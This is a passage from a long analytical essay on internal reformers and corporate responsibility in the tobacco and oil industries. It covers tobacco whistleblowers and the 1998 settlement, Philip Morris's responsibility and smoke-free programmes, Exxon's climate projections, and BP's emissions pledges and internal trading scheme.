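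Safer-cigarette research may also have been a way to keep people smoking. Philip Morris wanted a nicotine substitute that smokers would find just as rewarding, and Long hoped that Premier would win back people who had quit. Suppose that 40 out of 100 worried smokers would quit without a safer cigarette, but only 10 would quit with one. Then 90 people would keep smoking instead of 60. Even if all 90 switched, the new cigarette would have to cut the risk by more than a third to leave the group better off. These numbers are invented, but low-tar cigarettes show that the danger was real. Many people smoked them for their health, then inhaled harder to get the same nicotine and got no health benefit.

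A scientist such as DeNoble could therefore have been entirely sincere, succeeded completely, and still have done harm.

### How the secrets got out

Mold's story was the first to come out, when he testified in a New Jersey lawsuit over the death of Rose Cipollone, a smoker. The jury awarded $400,000 in 1988, but an appeal court reversed the award and the plaintiffs later dropped the case, according to *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*. The XA affair soon dropped out of the news.

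DeNoble's evidence had more effect. When FDA investigators contacted him in early 1994, he told them he had signed a secrecy agreement. But the FDA's commissioner told a congressional subcommittee about the rat study in March, and its chairman, Henry Waxman, released the withdrawn paper. On 14 April the heads of seven tobacco companies testified that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that they also agreed, under pressure from the subcommittee, to hand over their animal research. DeNoble testified two weeks later. Newspapers soon published internal documents that contradicted the executives. Many of these came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had copied them while working for a law firm that represented Brown and Williamson.

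In May 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to take the risk, didn't work against the state because it had never chosen to pay for their treatment. Nearly every other state eventually sued too. Deception and addiction were central to the states' case, according to *Tobacco Litigation Trials*, and insiders had the most to offer on these subjects.

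Wigand gave a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) for the states in 1995, despite his confidentiality agreement. Brown and Williamson sued him again and tried to discredit him. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls the deposition the most important evidence to come from inside the industry. The companies dropped their legal action against him only as part of a proposed national settlement in June 1997.

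Liggett was by then in financial trouble and had settled the states' lawsuits separately, agreeing to help the states against its rivals and to waive attorney-client privilege. The waiver freed Meyer to testify about the XA, twenty years after Greer had put lawyers in the meetings to keep them secret.

In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. The agreement and the lawsuits also made the companies' internal papers public. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives* (Wertz, Kyriss and colleagues, 2011) re-examined Philip Morris's research using the archive at the University of California, San Francisco, which then held about 60 million pages. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) credits such documents with helping to start negotiations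 for a global tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect health policy from the industry.

Litigation probably did more than the insiders to bring about the settlement. Mold's evidence changed little in 1988, when the plaintiff was one smoker's family. *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms' Top Threat* (Weinstein and Nelson, 1996) reported that the companies had still never paid any damages as of August 1996. The states had more money and a better legal argument than the family, and Mississippi sued more than a year before Wigand gave his deposition. The insiders made the companies' denials much harder to believe, which must have increased the pressure to settle, but nobody can say how much this added to the settlement.

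They also needed outside help to be heard. DeNoble had the support of a congressional subcommittee, Wigand had the states' lawyers, and Meyer could speak only because Liggett was desperate. Lawsuits eventually made their evidence count, although the threat of lawsuits had helped to defeat the scientists while they were employees. This help came years after the companies had stopped the work, and the settlement didn't require anyone to make a safer cigarette.

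## Philip Morris's responsibility programmes, 1999–2026

The public archive of tobacco company papers also covers the years just after the 1998 settlement, when senior managers at Philip Morris, America's largest cigarette company, invited staff to discuss how it should change. These papers make Philip Morris the best-documented case of people discussing reform inside a harmful firm. The managers knew that outsiders might read the papers, so staff may have left their frankest exchanges unrecorded.

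Michael Szymanczyk became chief executive of Philip Morris USA, the American cigarette business, in late 1997. The states' lawsuits convinced him that the company was "out of alignment" with what society expected. He changed its mission from being successful to being "responsible, effective, and respected".

### Societal alignment

In 1999 Steve Parrish, head of corporate affairs at the parent company, made "societal alignment" a worldwide goal. His staff were to find out what the public expected of a responsible tobacco company, then design programmes to meet those expectations. About 375 internal papers from 1994 to 2004 show that the idea began in 1996, when a consultant suggested presenting the company as "responsible and reasonable". The executives who took up the suggestion wanted a political climate that gave them "the freedom to prosper". Societal alignment therefore began as public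 relations, though it also gave employees who wanted real changes a chance to propose them.

Focus groups in three American cities said a responsible tobacco company would tell the truth about disease and addiction, support strong programmes against youth smoking, teach the public about the dangers, make amends for the past and develop less harmful products.

In 1997 Philip Morris told a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. In October 2000 it went further and accepted on its websites that smoking is addictive and causes serious disease. But it didn't admit deceiving anyone, and it kept its old position in court.

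Parrish's staff also decided which expectations were reasonable. They commissioned polls in seven countries, including Hungary, Switzerland and Turkey. In every country, more than two thirds of respondents wanted larger health warnings and higher tobacco taxes to pay for health care. The plans for four of these countries included neither measure, but each included a youth smoking prevention programme. In a 2004 American survey, 64 percent of people agreed that a company could sell cigarettes responsibly if it was honest, researched less hazardous ones and didn't advertise to children. The company found this view acceptable, but ignored the survey's finding that 59 percent thought the responsible thing for cigarette companies to do was to phase out cigarettes.

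### The corporate responsibility task force

In late 2000 Szymanczyk sponsored a task force to work out what responsibility should mean at Philip Morris USA. McDaniel and Malone (2012), in *The Big Why*, reconstructed its discussions from 150 internal papers dated 2000 to 2002, found by keyword search. The 23 members were senior employees and outside consultants, and management had chosen the employees for their progressive thinking. They were supposed to treat nothing as off limits during their nine months of work, but senior management kept the final decision, and a company lawyer on the task force reviewed all its documents.

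Szymanczyk asked the members how Philip Morris could create "social value" as well as profit. They called this problem "The Big Why" and several times asked, "Why do we exist?" One senior manager conceded that nobody except smokers saw any social value in the product. Members considered smokers' pleasure as an answer but were uneasy about it. Eventually they agreed with senior management that the company's contribution to social value was its return to its shareholder, which was the economic value they had set out to look beyond.

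They also discussed apologising. Focus groups had told them that the public wanted an apology, and at least one member thought the most important advice they could give was to acknowledge the past. Another warned that people would think an apology insincere unless the company also changed how it did business. In an early draft of their presentation to senior management, they asked whether the company needed to "reconcile our past". They dropped the question from later drafts, and in the final recommendations of July 2001 they wrote of "telling our story" instead. The Justice Department was then suing the tobacco companies and could have used an apology against them, but the surviving notes contain no explanation for the change.

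The boldest proposal concerned marketing. In January 2001 members discussed an "opt in" approach, under which Philip Morris would advertise only to adults who had already chosen to smoke. It would keep its brands out of any magazine with young readers and cut back displays in shops that young people used. The idea left a trace in the task force's statement of principles, which changed repeatedly during the year:

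| Draft, 2001 | Pledge on marketing |
|---|---|
| 2 April | Keep marketing appropriate to the health risks and "minimally visible to minors" |
| 11 April | Market responsibly to adult smokers and look for methods that limit visibility |
| 22 April | Market to adult smokers "responsibly" |
| 21 May | Also avoid appealing to nonsmokers, and encourage smokers who want to quit |
| 6 June | Market responsibly, "neither advocating smoking nor discouraging quitting" |
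| Autumn | Market responsibly "to adults who choose to smoke" |

An outsider could have checked the promise to limit visibility by counting advertisements. The final version rules out very little.

The April pledge lost its reference to visibility just after senior managers commented. Ellen Merlo, who sat on both the task force and the senior management team, redrafted it. She added a promise to "provide benefits for future generations", which was removed in May after another management review. The task force also consulted 27 employees, one of whom pointed out that nobody had defined responsible marketing. The May and June drafts partly defined it, but senior managers, lawyers and other departments then removed the definition. When task force members suggested clearer warnings about risk, legal reviewers replied in a note that "current warnings are adequate".

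It is therefore clear where ideas were vetoed, but not why. Most of the papers are brief notes of group meetings, and McDaniel and Malone couldn't tell who had argued for or against each idea. Szymanczyk's support allowed the task force to talk freely, but he never committed to its more expensive ideas. The three priorities the task force finally recommended were secondhand smoke, cigarette litter and supplier management. About a decade later, the company's website described work on litter and sustainable farming but didn't mention secondhand smoke.

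### Employees' ideas on youth smoking

Philip Morris also had to persuade its own staff that it had changed. *What Is Our Story?* (McDaniel and Malone, 2015) used the same method on 200 papers, mostly from 1999 to 2002, to see how employees reacted. In a 1998 survey, staff of the American cigarette business gave it 3.8 out of 5 for social responsibility. They gave only 2.8 to the statement that they could believe what senior management told them.

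Some employees took the new message seriously. The company had set up a department to prevent youth smoking, under a former marketing executive, Carolyn Levy, and offered employees $250 and a plaque for any idea it used. Between 1999 and 2002 they sent in at least 180 ideas, and three won. The winning ideas were to sponsor a television documentary on raising resilient children, advertise a school curriculum that the company already supported, and give prevention materials to religious organisations.

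The rejected ideas included raising the minimum smoking age to 21 nationwide and suspending shops that sold cigarettes to children. One employee proposed that the company stop making cigarettes and shut its plants. The department classed most of the rejected ideas as "currently out of scope", and McDaniel and Malone couldn't find out why.

The low success rate proves little by itself, because any suggestion scheme rejects most ideas and some of these were strange. One would have required smokers to carry a government card and sign away their right to sue. It is more telling that all three winning ideas were for publicity or educational material, and that none would have made cigarettes harder to sell.

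Many employees wanted less reform than management was offering. Some worried that preventing youth smoking would eventually put the company out of business. Most employees in focus groups disliked a planned advertisement telling smokers that light cigarettes are no safer than regular ones, and one asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?" Senior managers overruled them, and the company ran the advertisement almost unchanged from 2003 to 2005.

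### QuitAssist

Several internal task forces recommended that Philip Morris help adults to stop smoking, and in 2002 it formed a team to consider how. *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017) follows the team's work through archived web pages, published evaluations and 330 company documents from 1998 to 2005.

The team thought the company had unusual advantages, including a database with the names and addresses of 20 million smokers. In February 2003 the team estimated that a service with a website, a handbook, letters to those smokers, telephone counselling and research would cost $54.8 million in its first year. Bain and Company, one of its consultants, suggested that a $25 coupon for approved quitting aids could raise quit rates the most, for another $11 million a year.

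In September 2004, Philip Morris launched QuitAssist, a website and a guide that contained links to other organisations' advice and short accounts by people who had quit. The company left out the counselling, the coupons and the letters. Other consultants had warned that smokers would distrust the service unless the company explained why it was helping them to quit. The team tested six explanations on focus groups, but the website never gave a clear one.

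Cost is a weak explanation for these omissions. The company spent $17 million on QuitAssist in 2003 and 2004. It spent $8.3 billion on marketing in 2003 alone, so even the full plan with coupons would have cost less than 1 percent of a year's marketing spending. For 2005 it planned to spend $24.4 million on advertising its support for quitting, more than twice the estimated cost of the coupons.

From the start, the team had also limited its role to helping smokers who had already decided to quit, rather than persuading others to quit. McDaniel and colleagues suggest that letters to millions of smokers might have come too close to persuasion. They also think health organisations were unlikely to work with a tobacco company. In 2001, the American Lung Association had already refused to let an addiction treatment centre use Philip Morris's money to teach the association's quitting course to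 young smokers.

QuitAssist may have done harm. In one experiment, smokers who watched a QuitAssist advertisement were more likely to smoke afterwards than those who watched other public service advertisements. The researchers attributed this to the advertisement's repeated images and mentions of cigarettes. Other research found that smokers who knew of the advertisements were less confident about quitting and less likely to try, though this was only a correlation. Two planned evaluations at Duke University never led to published results.

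One of the team's more ambitious ideas, paying for research on quitting smoking, did survive. Philip Morris gave Duke $15 million in 2004 to set up a research centre, and more than $37 million by 2012, under a contract that didn't dictate the topics. McDaniel and colleagues, though strong critics of the industry, conclude from the team's extensive research that the team didn't set out to produce an empty gesture. This is close to decoupling, since the team seems to have been sincere but its work hardly affected the cigarette business.

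### The smoke-free strategy

The company split in 2008. Philip Morris USA stayed with the parent, by then called Altria, and Philip Morris International took the business in the rest of the world. In 2016 Philip Morris International announced that it wanted a "smoke-free future" and would eventually stop selling cigarettes. It planned to move smokers to other nicotine products, chiefly IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it.

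Smoke-free products have changed the business far more than the responsibility programmes did. They brought in 2.7 percent of revenue in 2016, according to *Smoke-Free Transition*, an analysis of the company's public data. In 2025 they brought in $16.9 billion, or 41.5 percent of revenue, and had about 43.5 million adult users, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Releases Value Report 2025, Sets Value Plan 2030+*.

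Cigarette volumes have changed less. The company shipped about 607 billion cigarettes in 2025, roughly 20 percent fewer than in 2017, but shipments barely fell in the last two years of that period. Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International*, a profile by tobacco control researchers at the University of Bath, gives 612.9 billion for 2023 and 616.8 billion for 2024.

In 2020 the company set an "aspirational" target of cutting its annual cigarette shipments to 550 billion by 2025, which it missed by about 10 percent. *Analysis of Philip Morris International's 'aspirational' target for its 2025 cigarette shipments* (Mehegan, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) fitted three statistical models to the company's quarterly shipments from 2008 to 2023. In all three, the company would easily have met the target if shipments had kept falling as they had before 2020, but the decline stalled after the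 announcement.

Higher prices have kept cigarettes profitable for Philip Morris International. In the third quarter of 2025 the company shipped 3.2 percent fewer cigarettes than a year earlier, but its revenue from cigarettes and other products that burn tobacco rose by 4.3 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, sales of these products grew by 6.4 percent, faster than the 4.1 percent growth in smoke-free products, according to Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing* (October 2026). Smoke-free products still made up more than 40 percent of revenue, though probably a slightly smaller share than a year earlier.

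### The dispute over harm reduction

Supporters of the strategy argue that many people will keep using nicotine whatever governments do. A smoker who switches completely to a product that doesn't burn should take in less of the carcinogens that burning creates. The company also argues that a strong position in cigarettes helps it speed up the switch.

The stalled shipments are weaker evidence against this case than they look. The company gained around 10 million smoke-free users in the two years to the end of 2025, according to The Moodie Davitt Report's *Travel retail shines for Philip Morris International as smoke-free drive accelerates*. If all of them had smoked ten cigarettes a day and then stopped, smokers would have bought 36.5 billion fewer cigarettes a year. But the company makes only about 23 percent of the cigarettes sold outside China, so if the new users had smoked every maker's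 brands in proportion to their sales, its own shipments would have fallen by about 8 billion, compared with the actual fall of about 6 billion.

However, the same figures would also fit a much worse outcome, in which some new users had never smoked, others used IQOS at work and smoked at home, and the fall in shipments came from people who had quit nicotine altogether. Telling these outcomes apart would take independent studies that follow individual users over several years.

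Critics also doubt the safety evidence. Most clinical trials of heated tobacco have had ties to the industry, and reviewers judged them unsuitable for assessing the effect on public health (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*). In 2017 Philip Morris set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World with close to $1 billion. The foundation called itself independent, but the Bath researchers regard it as a scientific lobby group for the company. Philip Morris stopped funding it in 2023.

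Another objection is that the company hasn't tried very hard to sell fewer cigarettes. It told investors in 2025 that Marlboro had reached its highest quarterly market share since 2008. Edwards and Hoek (2026), in *PMI’s 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk ‘smoke-free world’ rhetoric*, argue that a company claiming to transform itself should show "substantial, rapid and verifiable progress". Philip Morris's cigarette shipments since 2020 clearly don't meet that standard, though its revenue might.

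It is uncertain whether internal reformers had much influence on the strategy, because researchers have only a few leaked papers from these years. The strategy resembles what Victor DeNoble and Jeffrey Wigand thought their employers had hired them to do, with the obvious difference that smoke-free products now make money. They supplied about 43 percent of gross profit in 2025, slightly more than their share of revenue, according to Rallies' *Philip Morris Posts 14.8% EPS Growth to $7.54, 41.5% Revenues from Smoke-Free*. An executive could therefore back them without asking shareholders to give anything up, whereas the opt-in marketing plan of 2001 offered no income to replace the sales it might have lost.

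## Oil company climate scientists, 1977–1998

Exxon listened to its climate scientists much more than the tobacco companies had listened to theirs, at least at first. In July 1977 James Black, a senior company scientist, told Exxon's Management Committee that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. Several people asked for the text, according to the document archive Climate Files, so he wrote it up the following June.

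In 1978 he gave an updated talk to a wider group of Exxon scientists and managers. He said independent researchers expected the world to warm by 2 to 3°C if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. He also reported the view that people had five to ten years before "hard decisions" about energy might become critical.

### Exxon's research programme

Exxon responded by funding research. Henry Shaw, who led the early work, wanted a team good enough to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation", according to *Exxon’s Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels’ Role in Global Warming Decades Ago*, a 2015 Inside Climate News investigation based on internal papers and interviews.

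From 1979 to 1982, researchers on the supertanker Esso Atlantic measured carbon dioxide in the air and sea between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. They wanted to know how fast the deep ocean absorbed the gas, which would help estimate how soon warming might force a move away from fossil fuels. Exxon budgeted a little over $1 million for the three-year project, or roughly 0.1 percent of its research division's spending.

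In 1980 Exxon also assembled a team of climate modellers. Roger Cohen, who ran theoretical sciences at its research laboratories, reported in September 1982 that there was a clear scientific consensus that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C, and that Exxon's own analysis agreed. Cohen warned that publishing the analysis might attract the press because of Exxon's business, but he called publication an "ethical responsibility". Exxon followed his advice, and its researchers published at least three papers in 1983 and 1984. Philip Morris, by contrast, made Victor DeNoble withdraw his nicotine paper in 1983.

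In the same year as Cohen's report, Exxon's environmental affairs office wrote a primer for managers explaining that preventing global warming "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". The office marked the primer as not for distribution outside the company.

Oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, and Exxon cut its staff deeply, including many of the people working on climate. Those cuts probably had more to do with money than with what the scientists had found. Exxon reduced the research further late in the decade, just as climate change was becoming a political issue. But the work never stopped completely, and company scientists were still publishing climate projections in 2003.

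### Testing the projections

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how accurately the company's scientists had predicted warming. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers, and found 16 projections of future temperature in seven of the internal documents and five of the papers, dated 1977 to 2003. Twelve projections came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academics, and four came from outside research that the scientists had relayed.

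The first test compared rates of warming. Supran and colleagues fitted a straight line to each projection and another to the temperatures observed over the same years, up to 2019 at the latest. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero, and 10 of the 16 projections met this standard.

A good climate model can fail this test if its users guess wrongly how much fossil fuel people will burn. The second test therefore compared warming with the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. For each projection, Supran and colleagues worked out how much warming it implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

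implied warming = 3.7 × (temperature change ÷ change in forcing)

Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the researchers estimated the change in forcing as 5.35 × ln(final level ÷ initial level). If a projection had carbon dioxide rising from 340 to 410 parts per million and the temperature rising by 0.6°C, the forcing would increase by about 1.0. Since a doubling of carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7, the implied warming per doubling would be 3.7 × 0.6 ÷ 1.0, or about 2.2°C. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test.

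Some documents included several projections for different levels of emissions. When each graph or table is counted only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. The study reports that 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, which is the range across these four results. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C, compared with an average of 0.19°C in academic and government models from about the same period.

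The pass rates are an imperfect measure of quality because a vague projection with wide error bars passes more easily than a precise one. The study's "skill scores" handle this problem better by comparing a projection's errors with the errors from assuming no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one that does no better than that assumption scores zero. The 16 projections averaged 67 percent on both tests. On the first test, the projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

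### ExxonMobil's defence

In 2015 an ExxonMobil spokesman, Richard Keil, told Inside Climate News that the conclusions of the company's scientists had always been "solidly within the mainstream" of scientific opinion. The 2023 study strongly supports him on that point, but it criticizes the company's leaders for telling the public something else. In 2000, for example, chief executive Lee Raymond wrote that scientists didn't understand climate change well enough to make "reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013.

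The Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) quotes Supran calling the study the "nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's claim that its critics accuse it falsely. This goes a little too far, because the study can show what the scientists knew but not why executives spoke as they did. Supran and Oreskes had also given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, though that matters less for the scores, which anyone can recalculate from public documents.

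### Shell, Total and Elf

Shell was commissioning private climate research by 1981. In a confidential 1988 report on the greenhouse effect, Shell staff estimated how much of the world's carbon dioxide came from the company's products. They also warned that by the time anyone could detect the warming, it might be too late for effective countermeasures.

The French company Total had a warning even earlier. Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta (2021), in *Early warnings and emerging accountability*, found a 1971 article in Total's magazine predicting that carbon dioxide would reach 400 parts per million around 2010, with possibly "catastrophic consequences". Carbon dioxide reached that level in 2015. The article's author, François Durand-Dastès, was an academic rather than an employee, and the magazine was open to the public. The magazine didn't mention climate change again until after 1988.

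Elf, a French rival that Total absorbed in 1999, learned about global warming from Exxon. Its environmental director, Bernard Tramier, recalled that Exxon's staff briefed other oil companies at a meeting in Houston in 1984. Tramier told Elf's executive committee in 1986 that warming was inevitable, though its size was uncertain. He expected calls to tax fossil fuels and concluded that the industry would have to "prepare to defend itself".

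In 1988 the companies set up a joint working group, chaired by Duane LeVine of Exxon. LeVine advised them to emphasise the uncertainties in the science and the costs of acting on it.

### How accurate research coexisted with public doubt

Exxon's scientists reported to research managers and executives, while its public affairs staff communicated with people outside the company. A 1988 internal memo on public affairs strategy included a recommendation to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". The scientists' projections were about as uncertain as those of academics, and none included the possibility of no human-caused warming. Nobody at Exxon seems to have had the job of making its public statements agree with its research, so Cohen could publish his results in a specialist journal without public affairs staff having to change what they said.

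Exxon helped to found the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group. In 1995 the coalition's scientific advisers drafted a primer for its members. Leonard Bernstein, a Mobil employee, wrote in the draft that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect was well established and could not be denied. He also explained why the main arguments of climate sceptics were unconvincing. The coalition's operating committee could veto the primer, and it gave its approval only after asking the advisers to remove the section on the sceptics, which would have been the most awkward part for the coalition's campaign.

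The division of labour doesn't explain everything, because some scientists worked on both sides of it. Brian Flannery of Exxon and the academic Martin Hoffert published a projection in 1985 that earned a skill score of 99 percent on the first test, the highest of any. Flannery later joined LeVine's working group. Bonneuil and colleagues quote his 1992 text from an industry symposium in Rome, which described model projections as "controversial, uncertain, and without confirmation". His point about confirmation was reasonable, since seven years was too short to test his own projection, but he must have known what Exxon's research had found.

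Cohen also changed sides, as did Edward David, the former head of Exxon's research division. Both later published views that contradicted mainstream climate science.

### What the scientists asked for

In the papers that Inside Climate News quotes, none of Exxon's scientists asked the company to sell less oil. Black described the danger and when decisions might be needed. Shaw asked for a strong research team and Cohen asked for permission to publish, and Exxon granted both requests.

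The evidence for the larger ambitions comes mostly from later interviews. Edward Garvey, who worked on the tanker project, said in 2015 that Exxon had given up an opportunity "to lead". The climate scientist Michael Mann thought one prominent chief executive who cared about more than profit would have been enough. Some of Exxon's scientists may have felt the same way in 1982 and may have said so in conversation. But the written record shows that Exxon ignored the implications of its research, not that it rejected a proposal from its scientists to change the business.

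The record of internal reform is clearer at Elf. In 1993 its strategy director, Francis Girault, proposed that the company promote doubts about the greenhouse effect and support well-known scientists who would help. Tramier and some other managers grew uneasy with this hard line, and Tramier suggested that Elf accept the science and make some inexpensive cuts in its own emissions. Shortly before the Kyoto climate conference in 1997, chief executive Philippe Jaffré asked Tramier what he proposed. Tramier said Elf could cut its emissions by 15 percent without excessive expense, and Jaffré announced that target.

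Tramier had won the argument, but the proposal would cost Elf little. The target covered Elf's own operations and not the fuel it sold, and the industry had already defeated a European carbon tax. Outside pressure also helped him, because denial was becoming an embarrassment in Europe. BP and Shell left the Global Climate Coalition around the same time, and a senior Shell employee later said the company hadn't wanted to end up trapped in its lies like the tobacco companies. The account of Jaffré's decision comes from Tramier himself, in an interview more than twenty years later.

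### The lawsuits in late 2026

American states, cities and counties are now using the scientists' papers as evidence that oil companies deceived the public. The most important case began in 2018, when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor. The US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026 about whether the suit can go ahead, and has not yet ruled. Its decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed (Kusnetz 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The Trump administration wants the court to end the case, but some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments (Drugmand 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*).

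Meanwhile, cases in Minnesota, Connecticut and Vermont have reached discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. In Oregon, Multnomah County is seeking more than $51 billion from fossil fuel companies and trade associations. On 2 November a judge there denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss the case, according to Multnomah County (2026). She found that the claims arose from the companies' alleged misrepresentations and failures to warn, not from the emissions themselves.

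On that reasoning, what the companies knew matters a great deal, so their internal research could be valuable evidence. It could also help the defence, because Exxon published much of its best climate science and can argue that it didn't hide its scientists' findings. The plaintiffs will have to persuade juries that a few journal articles don't excuse decades of contrary public statements.

Massachusetts sued Exxon in 2019 and is still gathering evidence. *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'* (Manganis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company objected to a "massive fishing expedition" into hundreds of topics, some of them nearly 50 years old. That month the state disclosed some of what it had found. *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026), an opinion article hostile to the company, describes a 1992 paper on how global warming would affect drilling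 in the Arctic. The paper concluded that thinner ice would make offshore work "easier and less costly". Exxon was therefore willing to use climate predictions to assess its own operations while publicly stressing how uncertain those predictions were.

The state also questioned Joseph Weissman, a scientist in ExxonMobil's former programme to make fuel from algae. He said under oath that the claims in a 2018 press release about the programme were "patently false" and "I told them so." Black and Cohen had told Exxon about the climate, but Weissman objected to what the company told the public. The press release went out anyway, and his objection became public only because he had to testify.

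## Oil companies' climate pledges and their reversal, 1997–2026

BP's reformer was its chief executive, John Browne, whereas Bernard Tramier at Elf had to wait for his chief executive to ask before he could win an emissions target. In May 1997 Browne told an audience at Stanford University that it would be "unwise and potentially dangerous" to ignore the growing concern about the climate. In *Climate Change Speech* (1997), he committed BP to controlling its own emissions, paying for more research and growing its solar business to $1 billion in sales within ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry* quoted one industry figure as saying that Browne was "out of the church."

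Browne said alternative energy would come in addition to oil and gas, "not instead of" them. His emissions promise covered only BP's own operations. By his figures, these produced less than a tenth of the carbon that BP and the users of its products released, so a 10 percent cut would reduce the total by about 1 percent.

Steve Percy, who ran BP's American business when the company changed its position on climate, wrote in *BP's sustainability strategy* (2013) that BP wanted to avoid the public hostility tobacco companies had faced, was struggling to recruit engineers, and wanted a say in any climate laws. He said it did not act out of altruism. Percy describes the change as led from the very top. Browne, as chief executive, needed only his board's consent, whereas James Mold and Jeffrey Wigand had no support from a chief executive at the tobacco companies.

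### How BP traded emissions with itself

In September 1998 Browne set a target for BP to emit 10 percent less greenhouse gas by 2010 than it had in 1990. He also promised a company-wide emissions trading scheme to make the cuts cheaper, as Jeffrey Morgheim of BP explained in *BP's Emissions Trading System* (2001). BP worked on the idea with the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group.

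According to Nicholls in *Oil firms learn trading lessons*, BP capped its total emissions, lowered the cap by 2 percent a year and divided it among its business units as allowances. A unit that emitted less than its allowances permitted could sell its surplus allowances to a unit that emitted more.

Suppose a refinery and an oil platform each have to cut 10,000 tonnes, which costs the refinery $5 a tonne and the platform $30. If each makes its own cuts, BP spends $350,000. If the refinery makes all 20,000 tonnes of cuts and sells half of them to the platform, BP gets the same reduction for $100,000.

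BP tested its emissions trading scheme on 12 business units, then extended it to the whole company in 2000. No money changed hands, because tax authorities might have suspected BP of shifting profits between countries. But managers had some incentive to meet their emissions targets, which were one item on the scorecards that helped determine their pay. The average allowance price rose from $7.60 a tonne in 2000 to $36 in 2001 because people expected a shortage that never came.

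BP met its target at the end of 2001, nine years early. By its own count in *Fostering Emissions Reductions* (2016), emissions fell from 95 million tonnes in 1998 to 81 million in 2001. Browne wrote in *Beyond Kyoto* (2004) that the cuts had cost nothing overall and had added about $650 million to the company's value, because most of them came from stopping leaks and waste.

It is less clear that trading deserved the credit. Victor and House (2006) interviewed managers and traders for *BPʹs emissions trading system*, the first independent study of the scheme. They concluded that the scheme worked mainly by making people aware of cuts that saved money, and that the price of allowances gave them little incentive. Managers let the market run only until the cost exceeded what the company would tolerate. BP's climate change manager, Mark Akhurst, still thought the company would have taken longer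 to reach its target without the scheme.

BP stopped trading once it had met the target. Akhurst said the easy cuts were done, and that business units couldn't plan large investments around allowances that BP handed out one year at a time. Governments were also starting their own schemes. In March 2002 Browne promised to hold emissions at their 2001 level until 2010, although BP expected them to rise by 50 million tonnes without further action.

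Shell ran a weaker internal emissions trading scheme from 2000 to 2002. It was voluntary, covered about 30 percent of the group's emissions and carried no penalties. David Hone, Shell's vice president for climate change, compared it to playing with "Monopoly money". Halfway through, some units whose emissions had grown unexpectedly asked for extra allowances and got them. Hone said this destabilised the system because everyone could see that the cap was negotiable.

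### "Beyond Petroleum"

In 2000 BP began calling itself "Beyond Petroleum" and replaced its shield logo with a sunburst. Percy thought the new strategy helped the company recruit technical staff, and that BP's support for tougher fuel standards made its merger with the American oil company Amoco less contentious. Many critics called the new name greenwashing, or presenting a firm or product as better for the environment than it is.

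BP then had three serious accidents in five years. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and oil spilled at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska in 2006. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the industry's worst offshore spill. *Too far, too fast* (Blum, 2025) links BP's safety problems to its rapid acquisitions. The penalties for Deepwater Horizon will cost BP more than $1 billion a year until 2033.

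Browne left in 2007, and the following year BP dropped its emissions target two years early. It closed its solar business in 2011 after struggling to make money as panel prices fell, and in 2013 it tried and failed to sell its American wind farms. BP's emissions were 61.8 million tonnes in 2012, far below the level Browne had promised. But after Deepwater Horizon the company had sold billions of dollars of assets, including oilfields and refineries that presumably kept emitting under their new owners.

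### Looney's plan to produce less oil

Bernard Looney became BP's chief executive in February 2020 and went much further than Browne. In *Form 6-K* (2020), published that August, BP said it would cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030. It also pledged not to explore in new countries and to raise its low-carbon investment from about $500 million to $5 billion a year.

The plan had gaps. BP planned to make most of the cut through "active portfolio management", which largely meant selling oilfields to other companies. The plan also excluded BP's stake in the Russian company Rosneft, which produced nearly a third of BP's oil, according to Follow This' *BP lacks strategic clarity due to a discrepancy between words and actions*. Even so, no other large oil company had promised to shrink its main business so quickly.

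BP announced the plan during the pandemic, when oil prices had collapsed. Argus Media reported that BP halved its dividend the same day, its first cut since 2010. Looney told employees in a note that oil and gas would "fuel our transformation", and that BP would still spend around $9 billion a year on them.

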